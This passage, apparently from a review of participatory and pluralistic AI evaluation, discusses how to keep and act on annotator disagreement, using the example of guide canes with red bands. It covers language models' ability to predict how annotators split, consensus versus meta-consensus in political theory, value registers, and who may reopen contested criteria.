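- A system with Overton pluralism gives the whole range of reasonable answers in one response. Asked what a guide cane looks like, it would show canes with and without red bands and explain the difference.
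- A steerable system can take up a particular perspective when someone asks for it. A deafblind user could ask for canes like her own and get them.
- A system with distributional pluralism gives different answers about as often as people in a chosen population do. The participant in Pakistan who suggested that one picture in four could show a more modern woman wanted something close to this.

A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. An image generator that draws plain canes by default but adds red bands on request is steerable, but someone who asks for a hundred canes without mentioning bands will get only plain ones. The two tasks in Learning With Disagreements resemble the distributional and steerable forms, since in one the system predicts how the population's answers split and in the other it predicts a particular person's answer.

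*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan and colleagues, 2025) tested the first form. A representative US sample of 1,209 people judged how well eight language models' answers to 60 questions represented their own views. A model would score 1 if its answers covered every distinct viewpoint among the participants, and the average scores were between 0.35 and 0.41. Checking whether people find their own view in an answer is a more demanding test than checking whether the answer sounds balanced. The score also gives developers an incentive to include many views, so someone first has to decide which questions have several reasonable answers, because a system should not present two views on, for example, whether the dots in a picture form valid braille.

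### Can language models predict where people will disagree?

If a language model could predict how a community would split, evaluators could keep several answers without asking many people about every output. The model would have to find the items that people disagree about and estimate the split on each one. Estimating the split is harder. A model might correctly predict a minority of one in five but reverse the two sides, predicting that 80% of people will call a post hateful when only 20% do.

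Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested both skills on hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot answers. They tried 60 combinations of models and prompts. The models included several sizes of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with rewards for answers that a computer can check, and similar models without that training. On the items that people disagreed about most, the reasoning models estimated the split better than the others in only 18% of comparisons. Ni and colleagues suggest that training on problems with a single right answer may make a model less able to represent several answers.

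Ordinary models estimated the split better with step-by-step reasoning than without it in 70% of comparisons on the same items, so reasoning in writing was not harmful in itself. The form of the question mattered even more. In 98% of comparisons, asking a model what percentage of people would choose a label worked better than asking it ten times for the most likely label and counting the answers. A model asked for the most likely label may give the majority label all ten times, even if it could have predicted a close vote.

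Showing the model five labelled examples usually helped with hate speech but never improved the estimated split for chatbot helpfulness. These percentages measure how often one setting beat another, not by how much. The models are also at least a generation old.

More recent studies suggest that language models can often identify difficult items. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models were less certain about questions on court opinions when the human annotators agreed less. Most mismatches between a model and an individual annotator occurred because the model answered "hard to say" where the person had picked a side. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that changing the prompt altered the answers of several small models more on texts where human coders disagreed, although models from Mistral showed the opposite pattern. Of the text features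 tested as predictors of human disagreement, which included hedging language, only length helped, with coders disagreeing more on longer texts.

Another approach is to compare labels from different models. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro label 825 utterances that experts had already labelled. The more the models disagreed, the less accurate their majority label was. Labels varied much more between models from different companies than between models from the same company. An earlier attempt, which prompted models to imitate particular experts using the experts' own writing and dissertations, produced little variation. Because accuracy here meant matching the experts' label, the study shows that disagreement between models identifies hard items, which may not be the items that divide a community.

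Estimating how people's answers split remains difficult. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) reports this problem in emotion labeling and proposes ways to adjust the models' predictions to match human splits more closely.

For now, it makes sense to use these models to decide which outputs people should look at first. An evaluator could send her participants every picture on which three judge models disagree. She should also send a random sample of the rest, because the models may all miss the same objection. If none of them recognizes red bands as a sign of deafblindness, they could all pass or all fail a taped cane.

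### Objections to keeping several answers

Some disagreement is error, and recording it as a perspective treats mistakes as legitimate views. The survey *Beyond Consensus* cites a finding that annotators answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four tasks. If each answer to a yes-or-no question has the same independent chance of being a mistake, that rate implies mistakes in about 15% of answers. Five people who share the same view would then appear to disagree on 55% of items. Ni and colleagues reduced the problem by requiring at least two dissenters for their most divided items. At the same error rate, five people who share a view would produce two or more dissenters on only 16% of items.

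However, people may also answer inconsistently because they find both labels reasonable, choosing one on Monday and the other on Friday. A response set would record both. A dataset in the 2025 competition shows another way to distinguish these answers from mistakes. Four annotators labelled pairs of sentences and explained their labels, then later judged whether each label and explanation was valid. A label that its own annotator no longer accepts was probably a mistake, but the evaluator has better grounds for keeping one that the annotator still accepts, even if others do not.

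A second worry is that people in the same demographic group do not necessarily share a perspective. *Beyond Consensus* warns against assuming that individuals hold their group's average view, and reports that moral values influenced judgements of offensiveness more than geography or culture did. The competition's winning entry, *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025), supports this. Giving the model a rater's past labels greatly improved its predictions, while demographic information made almost no difference. Another team, however, found that nationality and ethnicity helped its smaller model.

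Group scores can be useful even when they predict individuals badly. Suppose a system satisfies 75% of one group and 55% of another. The best guess for anyone in either group is "satisfied", so knowing a person's group does not improve the guess. Yet the system serves the second group much worse. An evaluator can use demographic groups to check for this kind of gap, and use people's own labels or reasons to work out what each person thinks.

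Small groups cause a harder problem. If four of five deafblind participants accept a picture, the 95% confidence interval for the acceptance rate among deafblind people in general runs from about 38% to 96%. To narrow it to roughly ten points either way, the evaluator might need almost 100 people, which few participatory projects could recruit. Statisticians often use partial pooling, which combines a small group's data with everyone else's, and *Beyond Consensus* reports that it works well for modelling annotators. But it can also understate the disagreement the evaluator wants to find. Suppose only one of five deafblind participants accepts a picture that 80% of the whole community accepts. If she gives the community figure the weight of ten raters, the estimate for the group becomes (1 + 8) ÷ 15, or 60%, which suggests that most deafblind people accept a picture that four of the five participants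 rejected. She could publish the raw count beside the pooled estimate and ask the five for their reasons, which are informative even in a tiny sample.

Finally, even with several scores, someone still has to decide whether to release a system. If the scores agree, the dispute doesn't affect that decision. If they conflict, they at least show whom the decision will disadvantage and how. Guerdan and colleagues also argue that different users may reasonably settle the same unclear case in different ways. If raters aren't forced to choose a single label, a children's website could remove every comment that a fair number of them find toxic under some interpretation, while a forum for political debate could leave most of those comments up.

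### Cut-offs and groups still involve value choices

Setting a cut-off involves a value judgment, as the response sets for the toxic comment show. Eight of the ten raters accepted "toxic", and six accepted "not toxic". Two moderators could apply a 50% cut-off to these data and make opposite decisions. One removes a comment when at least half the raters accept "toxic", so would remove this one, while the other keeps a comment when at least half accept "not toxic", so would keep it. They disagree about whether it is worse to leave up a harmful comment or to take down a harmless one.

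Tie-breaking rules involve the same kind of judgement. In five of the African-language hate speech datasets used by Belay and colleagues, "hate" took priority when four annotators split evenly between two labels. This protects possible targets of hate speech but leads to more false accusations, so another team could defend the opposite rule.

The choice of groups can change a result even if the labels stay the same. Suppose a system passes only if at least 70% of every group accepts its outputs. As with the opinion groups in Polis, a few deafblind participants will have much influence only if the evaluator counts them as a separate group. But she cannot protect everyone by adding more groups, because each one makes the system more likely to fail by chance. If 80% of people in each of ten groups would accept the outputs, and she asks ten people from each, there is a 72% chance that acceptance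 in at least one group will be 60% or lower, and the system will fail.

Clustering raters by their labels still requires this choice, because someone has to set the number of clusters. Belay and colleagues base it on the smallest number of raters on any item, and prefer an odd number to prevent ties. A community with five distinct points of view would therefore get only three clusters if some of its items had three raters.

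## Who decides what to do with disagreement that remains

An evaluator who has discussed a dispute and scored both versions still has to decide whether to keep the group talking, publish both scores or let somebody choose one. She also has to decide who may raise the question again. Political theorists disagree about whether she should have aimed for agreement in the first place.

### Whether consensus is the right aim

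Jürgen Habermas made the best-known case for agreement in *Between Facts and Norms* (1996), where he argued that a law is legitimate only if all citizens could assent to it in a properly organised discussion. He distinguished this consensus, in which the same reasons convince everyone, from a compromise, which each party can accept for its own reasons. He accepted majority votes because real discussions run out of time, but he treated a vote as a pause in the discussion. The minority goes along with the result for now and can still try to win the majority over later.

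The same reasoning can apply to a rubric, even though a rubric is not a law. If cane users vote 7 to 3 to ban red tape, the ban is provisional, and the three objectors need a real opportunity to reopen it. The evaluator should also find out whether the seven supported the ban for the same reason.

John Rawls hoped that people could agree on basic principles from different moral starting points, which he called an overlapping consensus. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, doubt that this works when people differ deeply. They cite Jeremy Waldron's example of religious toleration. A Christian and a secular liberal may both support it, but they will mean slightly different things by it, and the difference appears in the hard cases the principle should settle. The same could happen with the criterion "people must be able to recognise the cane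 as a blind person's". One participant may support it because drivers need to notice the cane, and another because she wants blind people's own objects to be visible in public. They will agree about most pictures but may disagree about the taped one.

Chantal Mouffe thought that aiming for consensus was a mistake. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), she described every consensus as "a temporary result of a provisional hegemony" that always excludes someone. She argued that calling an agreement rational hides the exclusion and makes it harder for the losers to object. She wanted opponents to see each other as adversaries, who may legitimately keep fighting for their positions, rather than as enemies. On this view, even the criteria that the cane users agreed on deserve some suspicion, because Johnson and colleagues recruited partly through their own networks, and a cane user outside those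 networks might reject one of the criteria.

Mouffe's argument is a good reason to keep decisions open, but an evaluator needs some other basis for deciding what to publish in the meantime. As Dryzek and Niemeyer point out, Mouffe wanted to challenge differences that involve subordination, so she too needed some way to judge which positions belong in the debate.

### Agreeing about the dispute without settling it

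Dryzek and Niemeyer propose aiming for meta-consensus, which is agreement about which values, beliefs and options are legitimate. People can reach it and still make different choices. The proposal starts from the idea that a person's preference combines a value with a belief. In their example, a dispute over a road through an Australian rainforest, one group cared most about access for the local community and believed that the road provided it, so they wanted to keep it open. People can agree or disagree about each part separately, and each part has its own kind of meta-consensus. For the red tape, the three kinds might look like this:

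| What people disagree about | Consensus | Meta-consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Showing the most typical cane matters more than including deafblind users' canes. | Both aims are legitimate. |
| Beliefs | Most viewers will mistake the band for decoration. | That prediction and its opposite are both credible. |
| Choices | The rubric should forbid tape. | The options are to forbid tape, require it or leave it out. |

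Meta-consensus does not require people to accept every claim. A participant who thinks red bands never mean anything on a cane is wrong, and the group should correct her. Once she knows the facts, she can still prefer pictures of plain canes, and the others can accept her preference as reasonable.

Agreement about the options can also make a vote more meaningful. Suppose three participants rank the rules on tape:

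| Participant | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Forbid | Leave out | Require |
| B | Leave out | Require | Forbid |
| C | Require | Forbid | Leave out |

A majority prefers forbidding tape to leaving it out, a majority prefers leaving it out to requiring it, and a majority prefers requiring it to forbidding it. Every option loses to another, so whoever sets the order of the votes can determine the result.

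This cannot happen with an odd number of voters if the options can be placed on a line so that each person has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it. The economist Duncan Black showed in the 1940s that one option then beats each of the others. Here the line would run from "forbid" through "leave out" to "require". A and B already fit it. If C came to see the options the same way, she would rank leaving tape out second, and that option would beat each of the others by 2 to 1. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), Christian List and colleagues found that discussion in Deliberative Polls brought people's rankings closer to a common line, especially on issues that had received little public attention.

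But C may have a good reason for her original ranking. Perhaps she thinks any clear rule is better than none, because without one scorers will make up their own. Pressing her to adopt the others' line would make the vote tidier but lose her point. Dryzek and Niemeyer themselves warn that people should examine both what a meta-consensus contains and how the group reached it. The list of legitimate options can exclude people just as a final decision can.

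*The Ends of Deliberation* (Niemeyer and Dryzek, 2007) proposes two ideal outcomes, meta-consensus and "inter-subjective rationality". A group has the second when people who share reasons also share preferences, and people who differ on one differ on the other. An evaluator could check for it by comparing the reasons and preferences of every pair of participants. If two people accept the taped cane, one because deafblind people use such canes and the other because she likes the colour, they may disagree about another picture.

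### How earlier evaluators handled deadlock

Evaluators of schools and social programmes faced the same choice decades ago. In *Fourth Generation Evaluation* (1989), Egon Guba and Yvonna Lincoln put negotiation at the centre of evaluation. The evaluator collects each group's claims, concerns and issues and shows them to the other groups. She sets aside the points they then agree on, gathers information about the rest, and brings representatives together to negotiate. She reports anything they cannot settle as unresolved and takes it up again in a later round.

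In the cane example, the white sections would quickly drop off the agenda. The evaluator might then find out how many deafblind people in the UK use red bands and how other people interpret them, and present the findings to a meeting of cane users. If they still disagreed, she would describe both positions without choosing between them, because Guba and Lincoln saw the evaluator as a mediator.

In *Values in Evaluation and Social Research* (1999), Ernest House and Kenneth Howe proposed "deliberative democratic evaluation", which should include all relevant interests, let people work out their real interests through dialogue, and reach conclusions by careful reasoning. They argued against relying on negotiation alone, because participants' views can be mistaken and powerful groups can dominate. The evaluator therefore has to counter imbalances of power and weigh the evidence and arguments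 herself. When parties still disagree, she can reach a conclusion that some of them reject.

This guards against a stalemate that favors the stronger side, but it relies heavily on the evaluator. She can reasonably overrule someone who has misread a picture, though it is much harder to see what evidence would entitle a sighted researcher to decide whether tape misrepresents blind people's canes.

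Andy Stirling's *"Opening Up" and "Closing Down"* (2008) focuses on the form of the advice. Appraisal of a technology closes down a question when it gives decision-makers a single recommendation, and opens it up when it gives "plural and conditional" advice that sets out which option looks best under which assumptions. In earlier work on genetically modified crops, Stirling and Sue Mayer had people from different sides of the British debate choose their own criteria, score several ways of farming and weight the results. They then compared the rankings without merging them.

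In the earlier example of two image generators, the first scored higher when the rubric ignored tape, and the second when the rubric forbade it. Closed-down advice would name one winner, whereas opened-up advice would be that the first generator is better unless tape is unacceptable. A company buying one of them must still choose, but it can no longer present the choice as a purely technical result.

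Stirling also argued that participation does not guarantee openness, because a citizens' panel can close down a question as firmly as an expert panel can. For example, blind participants supplied the criteria for the cane rubric, but its single score gives no information about tape.

### Keeping a register of contested criteria

In *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism*, Mushkani turns these ideas into paperwork for cities that use AI to score streets or generate pictures of planned ones. The central document is a value register, which gives each criterion one of three statuses: fit for benchmarking, contested, or out of scope for the type of data. The status determines what the city may do with the results. A register for the cultural objects in the study by Johnson and colleagues might include these entries:

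| Criterion | Status | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The cane has white sections | Fit for benchmarking | One score, which can be used to rank generators |
| The cane has no red tape | Contested | Separate scores with and without the rule, and no combined ranking |
| The drum's head is made of the right material | Out of scope for pictures | No score from pictures alone |

The criterion in the drum entry is hard to judge. GPT-4o matched the human annotator on it for only 46% of images, and Johnson and colleagues note that people also struggle to recognise a material from a picture. Discussion cannot fix this because the pictures don't contain the necessary evidence.

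Each version of the register has a number and a date for its next review. An accompanying disagreement log records the opposing positions, the evidence people cited, what they failed to resolve and why. Each log must also specify a consequence, such as revising the criterion, restricting the system's use, collecting new evidence or pausing the system, and the person responsible for carrying it out. This makes the log more useful than meeting minutes, which nobody has to act on.

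The framework sets limits on use as well as on scores. A city could use street scores to decide where to look for accessibility problems, but not to enforce laws or make decisions about individuals. It could show residents generated pictures of a new square, but not cite their reactions as proof of public support.

Events that can trigger a pause include a cluster of complaints, a change in the system's behaviour, use of a contested criterion as if everyone had agreed to it, and harmful imagery. Some prompts about safety, for instance, produced pictures that included police, who can represent the opposite of safety to people they treat differently. Before restarting the system, staff must state which earlier version they have restored and what they need to redo.

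Mushkani's scheme is a proposal. The register, the log and the pause rules exist as templates, which the paper illustrates with an invented street redesign, and it does not report that Montréal or any other city has adopted them. Mushkani did work with community organisations and municipal partners in Montréal for three years, and residents rated the streets and pictures. He lists as open questions whether cities would ever use their power to pause a system and which contract terms they could keep up. He also acknowledges that officials could complete every form without responding to what residents say.

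The templates leave some of the hardest choices blank. They have a field for the level of disagreement that triggers a review, but no suggested number. Standing groups of participants, which Mushkani calls deliberative cells, can update the register and recommend a pause, but cannot order one. Council committees approve changes to a system's permitted uses, and each register must specify who can order a pause. If a city gives that power to the department that depends on the system, a recommendation may achieve little. It would be safer to give it to someone else, and to set the review thresholds before the first dispute, when nobody yet knows whom they will favour.

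### Who can reopen a closed criterion

Delgado and colleagues describe four modes of participation, which differ in how much people get to decide. In a cane project, researchers who *consult* participants would ask what they think of some pictures. Researchers who *include* participants would have them discuss options the researchers had drafted. Researchers who *collaborate* with participants would have them help draft the options. Participants *own* the project if they also decide how to settle disputes, including whether to vote and when to revisit a criterion.

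Johnson and colleagues call their work consultation. Participants gave their views in one-time workshops, and the researchers chose the criteria. Some of the researchers belonged to the communities, which gave them relevant knowledge but did not make them answerable to the participants. The ten participants met the researchers separately or in pairs and mostly did not know each other, so they had no group to speak for them, such as an association of cane users that could write to the researchers a year later and ask them to reconsider the tape. Johnson and colleagues mention projects with established organisations and community-owned projects as alternatives.

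Participants are usually involved only once. In 74 of the 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed, project leads chose most of the participants. Community members stayed involved throughout in only three. Eight projects let participants help shape the system's scope and purpose. None let them rule out AI as a solution, and none asked them early on to discuss how participation itself should work. These were design projects from 2023 or earlier, so the figures for evaluation today may differ. But if people leave after one session, they cannot object when researchers later drop or reword a criterion.

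In commercial and academic teams, whoever controls the software often makes the final decision. Chiang and colleagues found in their interviews that a dominant person usually had the final say on criteria, though that person's role varied by team. One interviewee said that developers had picked only the requirements they thought the language model could handle. The subject experts had supplied a fuller list but could not insist on it.

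MultEval makes this authority visible, because only an administrator can accept or reject a proposal. But the four teaching experts who tried it disagreed about what the role meant. At first they resisted having an administrator, and one said "we're all equal". They later chose a colleague, and some expected him to decide which criteria went in, while he thought he was only handling logistics. The difference did no harm in a session with so little conflict, but in a real dispute the group might have discovered too late that the software gave one person a veto. Chiang and colleagues suggest letting authority develop gradually as a team comes to understand its task. They also suggest replacing the ambiguous "like" with separate buttons for "reviewed", "support" and "block". A block button would let an objector stop a change from going through unnoticed, though the team would still need a rule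 for lifting the block.

These arrangements reflect an old argument about what the public can contribute. In *The Phantom Public* (1925), the journalist Walter Lippmann argued that ordinary people cannot master the details of every issue, and that their proper role is to back or oppose the people in charge. The philosopher John Dewey replied in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) that experts cannot know what people need unless people tell them. He wrote that the wearer of a shoe knows where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it.

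Most participatory evaluation follows Dewey's division of labour, in which the people affected identify a problem and experts fix it. Cane users, for example, say what is wrong with a picture, and researchers build the rubric. But this division leaves out a step, because someone also has to check whether the rubric captures the problem. If participants never see the finished rubric or the scores it produces, the researchers are judging their own work. Public events where volunteers try to make chatbots misbehave can have the same gap. Volunteers can show developers a failure, but they influence what counts as a failure only if the organisers let them challenge the categories.

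In *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, Mushkani uses the term "procedural standing" for people's ability to influence, contest, revise, veto or appeal decisions about a system. He distinguishes pluralism in a system's outputs from pluralism in who controls its categories. Reporting several answers doesn't settle who has authority over them. An evaluator could publish one score for people who accept tape and another for people who reject it, and still give neither group a way to add a third version or challenge the wording.

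To use a right to reopen a criterion, people need a published record showing that the question was closed, somewhere to send an objection, and a person who must answer it by a set date. The charter template in Mushkani's framework for cities includes all three, along with a route for escalation or appeal. Wikibench has a simpler version in which any participant can change a primary label or start a discussion about it. That suits a small group with shared norms, but a company whose score affects sales would probably face people trying to change the rubric for their own benefit.

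### The cost of asking again

Some of the researchers Delgado and colleagues interviewed wanted to give participants more power but lacked the time or money. Academic funding ran out before relationships had developed, and companies judged projects by targets set higher up. One researcher admitted that "participatory" could mean two hours of participation, but thought this was still better than nothing. Participants' time is limited too. An interviewee whose project allocated resources pointed out that nobody can vote a hundred times a day, so selected participants trained models to make the decisions for them. Such models save people's time, but they learn from past judgements, so people still have to notice when a criterion has become unfair and ask to change it.

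Evaluation adds another difficulty because developers keep releasing new models. Johnson and colleagues worked with 27 people to cover six objects from three communities. At that rate, covering two objects for each of a thousand communities would take 9,000 participants. They say their method is not feasible at the scale a developer of general-purpose models would need, and that involving communities in every stage of measurement may demand too much of both sides.

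Their main answer, like that of Nguyen and colleagues, is to concentrate participation on the definition. Suppose ten people spend two hours each on a rubric. That takes 20 hours of participants' time, however many models are later evaluated. If three of them instead each judged 300 pictures from every new model, at a minute per picture, they would spend 15 hours per model, or 120 hours after eight models.

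The study offers some evidence that a definition can still be useful for models people had not seen when they wrote it. Participants never saw pictures from GPT Image-1 or Flux, yet applying the drum rubric revealed different faults in each. GPT Image-1 mostly failed by adding decoration that real drums do not have, while Flux left out the black circle on the drumhead. A developer could use these results to decide what to fix without holding another workshop, though participants might have found new things to object to in those pictures.

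Johnson and colleagues suggest three other ways to save time. Participants could contribute at their own pace, for instance through a Delphi process. They could correct a rubric drafted by a language model instead of writing one from scratch. Or researchers could begin with themes from earlier studies, such as whether an object looks usable and whether people could confuse it with something else.

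Each of these has a drawback. Chiang and colleagues note that Delphi processes can themselves take substantial resources because of the repeated rounds. A draft can steer people towards accepting it, as in the erasure workshops. Themes from earlier studies may not fit the next community. Johnson and colleagues found that live conversation helped people commit to the project and explain how they wanted others to see their culture, but do not know how much of this benefit a lighter format would keep.

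They propose using the draft to decide where to spend effort. GPT-4o's rubric for the Kasavu saree overlapped a good deal with the participants' version, while its rubric for the braille notetaker was badly wrong. If a few community members read a draft and find serious errors, the evaluator knows she needs a full workshop. If they find none, she has saved some of their time. But a draft can be factually correct and still emphasize the wrong things, as with the notetaker's two kinds of keyboard. She should therefore ask readers both what is inaccurate and what they would prefer to see.

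An evaluator can decide when to reopen a criterion without calling everyone back for every release. She can score each new model with both versions of the tape rule and consult the participants when the choice of version changes which model ranks first. This check only covers disputes she already knows about, so she also needs a way to receive new objections and a fixed date for reviewing the rubric even if none arrive. The ten UK participants in the cultural artifacts study received £75 each, or £750 altogether. Paying ten people for a yearly review would be a small expense for a company that sells image generators. Recruiting them, preparing accessible materials and analysing what they say would cost more, and so might acting on their objections.
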